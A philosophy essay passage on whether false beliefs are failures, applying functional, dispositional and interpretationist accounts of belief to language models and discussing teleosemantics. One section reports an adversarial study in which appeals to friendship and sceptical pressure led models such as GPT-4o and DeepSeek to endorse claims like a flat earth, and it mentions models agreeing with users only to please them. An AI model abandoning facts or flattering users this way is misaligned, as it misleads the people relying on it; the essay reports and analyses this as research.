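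A normativist can weaken the norm so that it applies to a rabbit. If the rabbit believes there is a fox and there isn't one, its belief is mistaken, but the rabbit is not at fault. The stricter duties of adult humans would then need another source, perhaps their ability to reflect. Schnurr considers this a serious problem, because normativism was supposed to explain why people deserve criticism for their beliefs. It is a much smaller problem for someone who claims only that false beliefs are failures.

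The other option is to deny that animals have beliefs. Donald Davidson thought that a believer must have the concept of belief, which would exclude most animals and probably infants too. Schnurr replies with an argument from evolution. When a dog hears someone shake the food box and comes running, some mental state presumably connects the sound with the running. If that state were only a "proto-belief", humans should have proto-beliefs as well as beliefs, because they share much of their evolutionary history with dogs and evolution is slow to remove structures that are no longer useful, such as the tailbone. But humans are not aware of any such states, so Schnurr concludes that what dogs have is probably belief.

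She adds that proto-beliefs would not help normativists even if people did have them. If Jack poisoned his children because of a proto-belief that foxglove berries were edible, nobody would excuse him on the grounds that dogs have such states too.

This argument is rather speculative. The dog's kind of state might have developed into human belief, in which case humans would have no separate state of that kind to notice. Schnurr considers a similar suggestion, that humans and animals share one kind of state, which counts as belief only in humans, because of their greater abilities. She calls it sensible but says normativists can't accept it if they place the norm in the state itself.

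The problem raised by Molly and the coughing also arises for beliefs that owe almost nothing to evidence. If a state must meet a threshold of rationality to count as a belief, the worst-formed states are exempt from the norm. In another of Schnurr's examples, Mariah and Betty both conclude that Tom is lying, though he is telling the truth. Mariah, a former detective, relies mostly on his shifty manner and a little on racial prejudice. Betty relies mostly on prejudice. Suppose that evidence accounts for 80 per cent of Mariah's conviction and 20 per cent of Betty's, and that the threshold lies between them. Mariah then has a false belief that violates the norm, while Betty escapes criticism under it because her greater prejudice keeps her conviction from counting as a belief.

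The objection is powerful against any view on which the norm must help to produce each belief, but much weaker if the norm applies to a state because of its kind, whatever produced it. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and Ruth Millikan, whom Schnurr quotes, makes the same point about beliefs. She defines them by their function because she doubts that all of them, including the ones that fail, have many dispositions in common. Schnurr thinks that her main objections also apply to functional accounts, but a functional account can count Betty's conviction as a belief that has failed.

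Delusions are a hard case for almost every account of belief. They resist evidence, which is awkward for Wedgwood's account. Some people with delusions also don't act as one would expect. For example, a man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife may not look for her. Philosophers who define belief by its effects on action may have to say that he doesn't believe what he says. Schnurr lists several philosophers on each side of the dispute. Any definition of belief that requires a minimum of rationality or action will exclude some delusions that other people would call beliefs.

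### Telling beliefs apart without norms

If norms don't distinguish belief from other attitudes, something else must. One proposal is that a person believes p if and only if she is disposed to use p as a premise in deciding what to do and to act as if p were true. Acting on a suspicion is not the same as acting as if it were true. A woman who suspects her husband of an affair might hire a private detective, but if she were acting as if the affair were real, Schnurr remarks, she might call a divorce lawyer instead.

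Other cases are harder to explain away. Someone looking for a library guesses that it is on Jubilee Street and walks down that street. An office worker arranging a meeting assumes that his new colleague has young children and picks a time during school hours. Each acts as if something were true without believing it. A defender of the proposal could say that they are acting on beliefs about what is likely. Schnurr doubts this, because a creature that could not think about probabilities might still be able to guess.

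Her examples suggest a better answer. The office worker uses his assumption to choose a time, but he might not treat it as a reason to ask Nick to recommend a primary school. People act on guesses and assumptions mainly when little is at stake or time is short, and they act on beliefs much more generally. A disposition to rely on p for many purposes, including important ones, is at least a good sign of belief, though probably not a strict definition, since some beliefs about advanced mathematics will never affect what anyone does.

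Beliefs and assumptions may also differ in how they respond to evidence. Shah and Velleman hold that people form and revise beliefs in ways designed to reach the truth, but adopt an assumption because it is useful in an inquiry or argument and keep it only as long as it is useful. Schnurr objects that assumptions respond to evidence too, since nobody looking at an empty courtyard can assume that there is a pink elephant in it. They seem to mean different things by "assumption". An assumption made for the sake of argument can contradict what is in plain view, but a working assumption, like the one the office worker made about Nick, cannot easily do so.

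Working assumptions and guesses are therefore closer to belief, and the difference may be one of degree. Schnurr points out that no fixed amount of evidence separates them, because some people settle their opinions much faster than others. Any one person may still need more evidence to believe something than to guess it. She rejects this as a definition of belief, again because some creatures might have beliefs and never guess. But her objection is to defining belief by this comparison, and people can still use the comparison to tell a belief from a guess in someone who has both.

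Papineau appeals to function instead. Desires have the function of bringing about particular results, such as getting food. Beliefs have the function of carrying information that helps people choose actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active, rather than bringing about particular results of their own. This would also explain why people cannot believe whatever they like, because beliefs that followed wishes instead of evidence would be poor guides to action. Papineau compares this inability with blinking. A person can't help blinking when something flies at her eye, even if she would win a bet by keeping it open, but it doesn't follow that she ought to blink.

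### Believers and schmelievers

To test whether the norm matters, Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers". They have states whose function is to track the truth. Perception prompts these states, which guide action just as beliefs do. But schmelievers are neither subject nor sensitive to any general requirement that the states be true. They may still take care to avoid errors that would harm someone.

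Suppose a schmeliever sees ice on a river, comes to represent the river as frozen and walks out onto it to reach the other side. When the ice cracks, she changes her mind and runs back. What she saw, what she wanted and how she represented the river explain all of this. Adding that her state ought to have been true would not help to explain why she walked out or ran back.

Schmelievers would probably differ from humans in other ways. They might not bother to correct each other about the kings of Assyria, or feel embarrassed at getting one wrong. But these differences arise because humans enforce a standard of truth and care about meeting it, which is a fact about what people do. A normativist may reply that we also use talk of belief to assess people, and that schmelievers are not open to the same assessment. That could be so, but it gives no reason to think that schmeliefs would explain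 behaviour any less well.

Papineau later describes schmelievers in more extreme terms, as beings with no inclination to match their states to their evidence. Such a schmeliever would differ greatly from a believer, since she might go on representing the river as frozen while the ice broke under her. But the difference is that she lacks responsiveness to evidence, and one can describe that without mentioning a norm.

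Even the original schmelievers are subject to a standard, because Papineau gives their states the function of tracking the truth. If a schmeliever's state represents the river as frozen and it is not, the state has failed to perform its function, though she has broken no rule. A creature without even this standard would need states with no function at all. If such a creature walked onto thin ice, the causes and effects of its inner states could still explain its movements, but it would be much less clear why any of those states was mistaken about the river.

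## Functional accounts of belief applied to learned models

Functional accounts of belief start from the idea that a state may be a belief because of what it does, even if nothing makes it a failure when it is false. Some accounts require an inner state with a particular role, while others consider only how the whole system behaves, so the test for a trained model depends on the account. Few of these accounts treat falsity as a failure in its own right.

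### A role in a theory

According to functional-role representationalism, to believe p is to have an inner state that represents p and has the causes and effects typical of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, associate the view with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. The definition looks circular, because the typical effects of a belief depend on other mental states. For example, believing that the café is open and wanting coffee can together send a person there, but neither would do so without the other.

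David Lewis avoided the circle with a technique he took from Frank Ramsey. It begins with a theory of how the states work, such as this very small one:

- A person who sees that p usually comes to believe p.
- A person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, usually comes to believe q.
- A person who wants q, and believes that doing A will bring about q, usually does A.

The next step is to join these claims into one long sentence T, replace "believes" with the variable B and "wants" with the variable D, and say that some pair of states fits:

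∃B ∃D T(B, D)

Belief is then whatever state takes the place of B. The new sentence still mentions seeing and doing, but it no longer uses the words it was meant to define. A realistic version would replace the toy theory with most of common-sense psychology, and a state would count as belief if it fit that theory well enough.

This definition includes no correctness norm. One could add "a false belief is a mistake" to the theory, since most people accept it, but the account would then no longer be reductive. The theory does imply that beliefs tend to be true, because they follow perception and valid inference, but it doesn't imply that false beliefs are mistakes.

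On a functional account, for a trained model to believe p, it would need a pattern of activations that represents p. The pattern would have to arise when the input supports p, combine with other representations to produce new ones, and guide the output in different ways depending on the task. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as two questions, first whether models have representations at all and then whether they have stable dispositions to act.

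For the first part, they take conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that models meet each of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers used probes on the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited the activations to alter a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. So the activations carried information about the board, and the model used it to predict moves.

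Other theories require representations to share the structure of what they represent. GPT-3 could give suitable numerical colour codes for blues after seeing examples that paired names for reds with their codes. Fodor also wanted representations to take part in recognisable reasoning. GPT-4 judged whether improvised objects counted as mops or pencils much as people do, giving more weight to an object's structure and use than to the reason someone made it. Some theories also require a history of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training supplies one. Whether such a history explains how a state can be mistaken depends on the theory of content.

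This is a good case that the model has representations, but a weaker case that they represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar, which allows some moves and excludes others. A supposition could also meet all of these conditions, so a representation needs something more to be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for identifying which representations qualify as beliefs.

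Grace Helton argues that a person has a belief only if she ought to change it when she meets strong evidence against it, and that she ought to change it only if she can. This suggests a different obstacle, because a deployed model's weights are fixed, so it may seem unable to change its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model adapts to examples and corrections within a conversation, because its activations change. The weights might still hold representations that guide the model but never respond to evidence. This view has the odd but not absurd consequence that a model could have beliefs only during conversations.

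### Dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defines belief without appealing to inner representations. In his example, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous is just being disposed to call them hideous if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and so on. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes, so a believer may keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be equally extraverted, whatever internal processes produced them.

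To meet this standard for the belief that Paris is the capital of France, a model would need to name Paris when asked, correct a user who says Lyon, send a traveller looking for the French parliament to Paris, and infer that a story set in the French capital takes place there. It would have to do such things across a wide range of situations. A model that only produces text could qualify if what a system says is enough. It could not if belief requires bodily action, though a robot might still qualify.

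Schwitzgebel's preferred version also counts conscious experiences, such as surprise and inner speech, so a system with no experiences would be at best a borderline believer. He expects people to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, so he proposes the term "belief*" for a state with the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive ones definable in terms of behaviour. People could then say that a nursing robot believes* the pills are in the second drawer, and he thinks it would be forgivable if they forgot to pronounce the asterisk.

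On this account, a state's history is irrelevant except where having the dispositions depends on it. The central argument's premise about training objectives therefore has no direct force, since a model with the right dispositions has beliefs whatever its developers trained it to do. But the account contains no correctness norm. A dispositionalist can say that people are usually surprised and change their minds when they discover that a belief is false, but this gives no reason to call a false belief defective if nobody ever discovers the error.

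The proviso that nothing interferes is also harder to apply to a model. When a person praises a friend's awful dungarees, there are usually other signs of what the person really thinks of them. If a model agrees with a user that the earth is flat, its answer alone doesn't show whether it lacks the belief that the earth is round or has that belief but a tendency to agree with users is masking it.

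### Belief as part of the best explanation

Interpretationists, the best-known of whom are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, also look to behaviour, but they ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions together. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge explanations by their accuracy, power (how wide a range of circumstances they cover) and tractability (how easily one can work out their predictions).

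The animist explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but has no predictive power, because we can't independently tell when the apple wants to fall. Explaining someone's trip to a coffee shop by her desire for coffee is less accurate than explaining it by atomic physics, but it is far easier and also predicts that she won't want a fifth cup. Treating the early chatbot ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it, so someone it convinced for an hour that it had beliefs would still be wrong.

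Lederman and Mahowald think that an interpretationist can already make a case that language models have beliefs. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then outputs that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. The model's weights and training fully explain this output, but it is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes what the user said. The same method works for errors. If the model outputs, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, someone who supposes that it believes this can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. Interpretationists would conclude that the model had no beliefs if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent.

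Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in the second part of their case. One worry is that a model can do little except produce text. They answer that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with bargaining games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but as the responder it tended to ask for less if it had already played the proposer.

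Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously, since a slight change of wording can produce very different behaviour. Perhaps each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs, though this raises the further question of whose beliefs they are. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion allows the model to have stable beliefs but makes them much harder to identify. If a model that agrees the earth is flat may only be trying to please, the same may be true when it tells another user that the earth is round. They conclude that the evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle whether models have beliefs.

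### The principle of charity

Any behaviour fits more than one combination of belief and desire. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may think that umbrellas attract rain and want to get soaked. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer the reading on which the speaker is mostly consistent and, as far as the interpreter can judge, mostly right. In Lewis's version, the interpreter should ascribe the beliefs and desires that the person ought to have, given the life she has led.

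Charity tells interpreters how to assign contents to beliefs, and is not a norm requiring beliefs to be true. If an interpreter ignores it and takes the woman's umbrella as a sign that she wants to get soaked, only the interpreter has made a mistake. Charity also applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, so a good interpretation can leave someone with many false beliefs, and the principle does not imply that any one of them is defective.

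Suppose the cracks in a wall look like a map of Norfolk. Someone can turn the map until as many cracks as possible line up with roads. Any cracks that still do not match are not mistakes, because finding the best match does not make the wall answerable to the geography of Norfolk. Similarly, an interpreter who uses the principle of charity may find the contents that best fit a model's states without giving those states their own standard of correctness.

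Davidson would reject the comparison, since he thought a creature must be largely rational to have beliefs at all. But on his view, a creature that falls far enough short of rationality has no beliefs, so it is not a bad believer. Lewis's version mentions what a person ought to believe, so it is not fully reductive as it stands, though this "ought" concerns her evidence.

Interpretationism can still provide a standard for beliefs, derived from the system's goals. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system believes whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. A false belief can then be faulty because it leads to actions that fail to achieve those goals. This accounts for the error of someone who walks onto thin ice, but not for that of someone whose actions all succeed despite a false belief about the kings of Assyria.

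### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald direct another argument at bibliotechnism, their name for the view that language models only pass on what humans have written. On this view, a model is like a library or a photocopier, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a photocopier prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the author of the original used it to refer to him.

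Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists can explain these. The words inherit their meanings from the training text, and the way the model combines them depends on that text being intelligible. If the developers had trained the model on gibberish, it would have produced gibberish.

A model's use of new names is harder to explain than its use of names from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the training data used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a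 task in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before the model drew them.

On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. If the model had no such intention, a human must have supplied it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways this might have happened.

- The people who rated the model's outputs might have supplied it, but models without that training seem able to use new names too.
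- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first could produce names that refer.
- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the same prompt could come from a random process, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
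- The reader's interpretation might be enough. But if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, and the frog would still not be speaking English.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the second suggestion, appealing to design intention to explain how a model's words can refer. A bibliotechnist could also say that the description of Robespierre, written entirely in old words, gives the new name "Marion Starlight" its reference. But nothing in the description itself makes it a definition of the name rather than a series of claims about its bearer, and a natural explanation is that someone intended it as a definition.

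Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the new names are some evidence for attitudes, and they have some sympathy with denying that the names mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs have no literal meaning, because such meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. Both sides connect meaning with intention, so the argument from the names' meaning to attitudes is only as strong as the impression that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone. Even if that argument succeeds, it shows that a model has intentions, and leaves open whether its false beliefs would be failures.

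### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers avoids some of these disputes with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. This leaves open whether the system really has beliefs. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the things people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

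Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" is useful to someone who only wants to predict what a model will do. It differs from "belief*", which sets aside consciousness but comes with an account of the dispositions a system needs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's belief is real. A quasi-interpretivist can exclude ELIZA by requiring that an interpretation explain a system's behaviour better than a lookup table does. The second objection is fair, but the term was not designed to settle whether a model's belief is real. An observer can compare a quasi-belief with the facts and call it false, but the term also leaves open whether that falsity is a failure.

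### Belief read off preferences

Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire together. To believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. Decision theorists turned a similar idea into a way of measuring belief. The statistician Leonard Savage treated an act f as giving an outcome f(s) in each possible state of the world s. He proved that if a person's preferences between acts obey certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u, such that she prefers f to g just when

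Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s))

This is the form for finitely many states. P gives her credences, and u measures how much she values the outcomes. One axiom is that if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h. Another is that her choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome.

Suppose someone can choose between £100 if Canberra is the capital of Australia and £100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. If she finds the offers equally attractive when 90 of the balls are red, her credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.9. How much she values money doesn't matter, because both offers have the same prize. But the method assumes that she values the prize equally whether or not Canberra is the capital. Someone from Sydney might be unable to enjoy the money if Canberra were the capital, and the method would then give the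 wrong credence for her.

A trained model would satisfy this account if its choices formed a stable enough pattern of preferences. Researchers could offer it many pairs of gambles, vary the wording and the prizes, and check whether its choices consistently implied the same credence. A chatbot's statement that it would take a bet is poor evidence, since the bet is never settled. A better test might be how much of a limited budget a model uses to check a claim before relying on it.

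Savage's axioms, often treated as norms of rationality, concern how a person's preferences fit together. Someone almost certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia can satisfy them all. The falsity of her belief can matter to her because she will tend to lose money betting on it, but the axioms themselves don't require beliefs to be true.

### How firmly models hold to basic facts

Instability is a problem for all four accounts, because a state that appears or disappears depending on a question's wording explains little and supports no lasting disposition. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for instability in claims that should be among the most stable. They count a model as believing a claim if it consistently asserts the claim, gives relevant reasons for it and draws the appropriate inferences. A core belief is one so central to a person's worldview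 that she will hardly ever give it up.

They tested eight models available by October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with one of five false claims: that the earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. The models initially rejected them. The researchers then pressed each model to accept something that conflicted with its answer, using four kinds of pressure:

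- epistemic, telling the model that it only repeats its training data and so knows nothing;
- relational, asking it to trust the user as a friend or partner;
- concession exploitation, using small admissions to demand larger ones;
- meta-argumentative, criticising how it argues instead of answering its arguments.

The test used five fresh conversations for each model and claim, up to 200 for each group of models. A model failed on a claim if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement in any of those five conversations.

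Appeals to friendship or trust were enough to make all eight older models change their answers, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner output the claim that the earth was flat after a user asked it to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did not change their answers under this kind of pressure. But these models eventually did so once the researchers added sceptical arguments and then attacks on the models' style of arguing. Sokol and colleagues conclude that none of the models has core beliefs.

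The study shows that determined people can talk a model out of basic facts, but it reports no failure rates, so a lapse in one of five conversations counts the same as a lapse in all five. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations. Philosophy students sometimes admit under sceptical questioning that they don't know whether 2 + 2 = 4, which is very different from believing that it makes 5. The score also depended on what a model said about the claim, not on whether it would then add up a bill differently. After agreeing that the earth was flat, GPT-4o described how the horizon, day and night would work on a flat earth, but Sokol and colleagues accept that this could be mere supposition.

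The results still matter for dispositional and interpretationist accounts, because the pressure included no specific evidence for the false claims. A model that stops saying the earth is round to preserve a friendship isn't responding to evidence about the earth. But resisting the pressure wouldn't have shown that a state was answerable to truth either, since core beliefs need not be true, according to Sokol and colleagues, and a lifelong flat-earther might never give up hers.

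### Agents that use tools

Many doubts about belief in language models date from a time when the models did little except answer questions. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that Shanahan did not mean to rule out belief in every system built from a language model. The bare model does nothing until it is part of a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks the idea of belief "is bound up with behaviour", so the word becomes more appropriate as the systems do more, though he did not think it applied to a simple chatbot without qualification.

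Developers now use language models to run agents that search files, write and test programs, and work on a task for hours. This removes most of the worry that models have too little behaviour to interpret. Suppose an agent looks for a settings file in one folder, gets an error, searches elsewhere and then uses the new location in everything it writes. The hypothesis that it believed the file was in the first folder and then changed its mind predicts a series of actions in circumstances that one can specify independently, which is what Lederman and Mahowald mean by power.

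Long tasks also make it easier to separate beliefs from desires. In conversation, a wish to please could explain almost any answer. An agent that wants to please by finishing a program still has to open the right file. If it uses the same file location for several purposes, its actions become harder to explain without supposing that it represents the file as being there. Researchers can also vary the instructions and see whether the agent keeps its plan, which is the kind of test Goldstein and Levinstein wanted.

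But agents can still change course when someone rewords their instructions, and interpreters who have more behaviour to examine can find more inconsistency as well as more order. The agent's notes, stored files and surrounding software may also serve some of the functions of a person's memory, so a stable plan need not depend on a stable state inside the model.

False states can also make an agent's actions fail. An agent with the wrong location for a file, for example, will often fail at its task. This strengthens the case for a derived standard, but only where the error affects the outcome. If the agent wrongly represents an old backup as complete but never needs it, the program may work perfectly, and judging the state by task success would miss the error.

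## How a physical state can be mistaken

When we call the agent wrong about the backup, we assume that one of its states means "the backup is complete". But the state is only a pattern of numbers, just as a person's belief is presumably only a pattern of activity in her brain. Anyone who wants to explain belief without taking norms or meanings as basic has to show how a pattern with causes and effects can be about something, and how it can be wrong about it.

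### The disjunction problem

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it correlates with. Suppose a feature inside an image classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs and fires on 95 of 100 horses, 5 of 50 dimly lit cows and none of the other 850 pictures. Researchers would probably say that the feature means "horse" and was wrong about five cows. But it might instead mean "horse or dimly lit cow", in which case none of its 100 firings was wrong. It would still have missed most of the dimly lit cows, but missing something is different from misrepresenting it.

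The counts are the same either way, so they can't show whether there were five mistakes or none. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Whenever a state seems to be mistaken, one can add the cause of the error to its content with an "or", and the state then counts as correct.

Perhaps the feature represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. Mutual information measures the strength of a correlation as the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the five cow pictures that set off the feature were the only ones with a horse-like outline. The candidates then compare as follows.

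| What the feature might mean | Pictures that fit | False firings | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 5 | 0.40 bits |
| Horse or dimly lit cow | 150 | 0 | 0.33 bits |
| Horse, or dimly lit cow with a horse-like outline | 105 | 0 | 0.44 bits |
| Whatever pattern of pixels sets off the feature | 100 | 0 | 0.47 bits |

Under this rule, "horse" does better than "horse or dimly lit cow". But "horse or one of the cows that caused the errors" does better still, and the pattern of pixels does best, because the feature fires exactly when that pattern is present. So the rule favours contents under which the feature never fires falsely. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) points out that his belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that he has been thinking about food than that there is milk in the fridge, but the belief is about the milk.

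Another option is to consider only good conditions, such as daylight, in which only horses set off the feature. But it is hard to say which conditions are good without already knowing what the feature represents. Dim light is a bad condition if the feature is meant to tell horses from cows, but a good one if it is meant to detect dimly lit cows.

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is that wrong causes depend on right ones. Cows set off the feature only because horses do, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. Horses would still set it off if cows didn't. Fodor applies this to an "intact" perceiver, though, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* takes to mean someone whose perceptual systems are functioning properly. His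 theory may therefore need an account of function after all.

The problem affects research on neural networks too. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published conversation between John and Steve, John points out that researchers might conclude that a feature that fires for horses and some cows represents several unrelated things, when it represents horses and is sometimes wrong. Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which large models' internal states grow more alike because the models are approximating a single underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Even if two models matched perfectly on that measure, it would still be unclear whether either represented a dimly lit cow as a horse.

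A large, systematic error can leave the amount of information unchanged. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so she reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states still depend on where things are as closely as anyone else's. So an account that considers only information can't explain her mistake by saying that she misrepresents where the object is.

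### Dispositions and mistakes

Facts about how a system would respond to further cases don't help either. Saul Kripke argues this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with the example of someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus" all along. She might have meant "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

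That she was always disposed to say 125 does not settle the question, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, some strange function fits all her answers, including the ones that are wrong as addition. Her dispositions determine what she will say, but not which of her answers are errors. Counting only the dispositions she would have if she made no errors assumes the distinction between correct answers and errors that dispositions were supposed to explain.

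The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a similar limit on accounts that identify a thing's function with some of its actual dispositions. On such an account, a thing cannot have a function it is unable to perform, so nothing can malfunction.

### From selection to misrepresentation

Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function, avoids this difficulty by appealing to history. The explanation has four steps.

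1. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and also made a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so selection favoured hearts because they pumped.
2. Pumping is therefore the proper function of the heart, while thumping is a side effect.
3. A heart that can't pump still has this function, because the function comes from the history of hearts and not from what this heart can do. So it malfunctions.
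4. Suppose that selection favoured some state in an animal's brain because it occurred when a predator was near. The state is then supposed to occur when a predator is near, and if it occurs when none is, it misrepresents.

A state can misrepresent even when nothing is broken, so Steve's description of misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction is slightly misleading. A person who mistakes a cow for a horse at night may have eyes and a brain that work perfectly. Her state still fails to do what it is supposed to do, just as most sperm fail to fertilise an egg.

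Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain the fourth step differently. Dretske starts from indication, which he defines strictly. A state R indicates a condition C only if, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it wouldn't if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. If a state indicates some condition C, then C must be the case whenever the state occurs, so indication can't be false. But a state can have the function of indicating C and fail to do so. On Dretske's theory, roughly, a state represents C if learning or selection gave it a role in guiding movement because it indicated C.

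This definition is too strict for many real systems. Under it, a state must never occur without C while it is acquiring its function. If the classifier's training photographs were like the test photographs, the probability of a horse given the feature was only 0.95, so the feature could not have acquired the function of indicating horses. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, adds that Dretske's appeal to a learning period presupposes a system already organised to acquire such a function.

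Millikan does not require a state to be perfectly reliable, because he explains its meaning by how other systems use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. Most slaps could be false alarms, as long as enough were true for diving to help beavers survive. On Millikan's theory, then, a signal can be wrong most of the time and still be answerable to truth.

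Neander looks instead at what produces the state. A visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red things, because selection favoured earlier systems for being disposed to do so. Light from a red thing also causes the state, but the system responds to the thing by responding to the light, not the other way round. So on Neander's theory the state represents the red thing and not the light.

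### The frog and the pellet

A frog will snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it, because its visual system responds to anything small, dark and moving. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on which of these theories is right.

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means "frog food", because snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food to catch. The pellet isn't food, so the state is false. Neander argues that selection can't have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never been able to detect it. On her theory, the state means roughly "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet. Her theory still allows for error, since a frog with brain damage may try to catch an experimenter's hand.

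Fodor objected that functions can't determine whether the frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things if the two always went together in the frog's environment. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes. The heart's pumping and thumping always went together too, but only the pumping helped to preserve hearts. This answer works for the heart but not for the frog. The frog's ancestors got food by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the prey's appearance and its food value contributed to their survival. Papineau accepts that the content may be indeterminate in an animal without distinct beliefs and desires.

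In a story by Paul Pietroski, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill towards the red sunrise, which happens to take them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, even though a living kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state means "red".

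These disputes leave intact the claim that functions make error possible, but they show that knowing what selection favoured is not always enough to identify the error. A researcher studying a network would also have to decide whether its states represent what triggers them or what made responding useful.

### States with no ancestors

Beliefs raise a further problem because many of them are new. Nobody's ancestors had beliefs about last week's cricket results, so selection can't have favoured those beliefs directly. Millikan's solution is that a mechanism can pass a function on to what it produces. An octopus has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to its surroundings. On an unfamiliar seabed, it may produce a pattern that no octopus has had before, and that pattern has the derived function of matching that seabed. In the same way, if infants have evolved a mechanism for recognising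 people by their faces, a new state in a baby can have the derived function of tracking his father.

Derived functions work less well for general-purpose learning. Shea gives the example of someone who learns the song of a loon, a water bird. The learning mechanism's function is just to find useful patterns in what the person hears. This doesn't settle whether the new state is supposed to track loons in general, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

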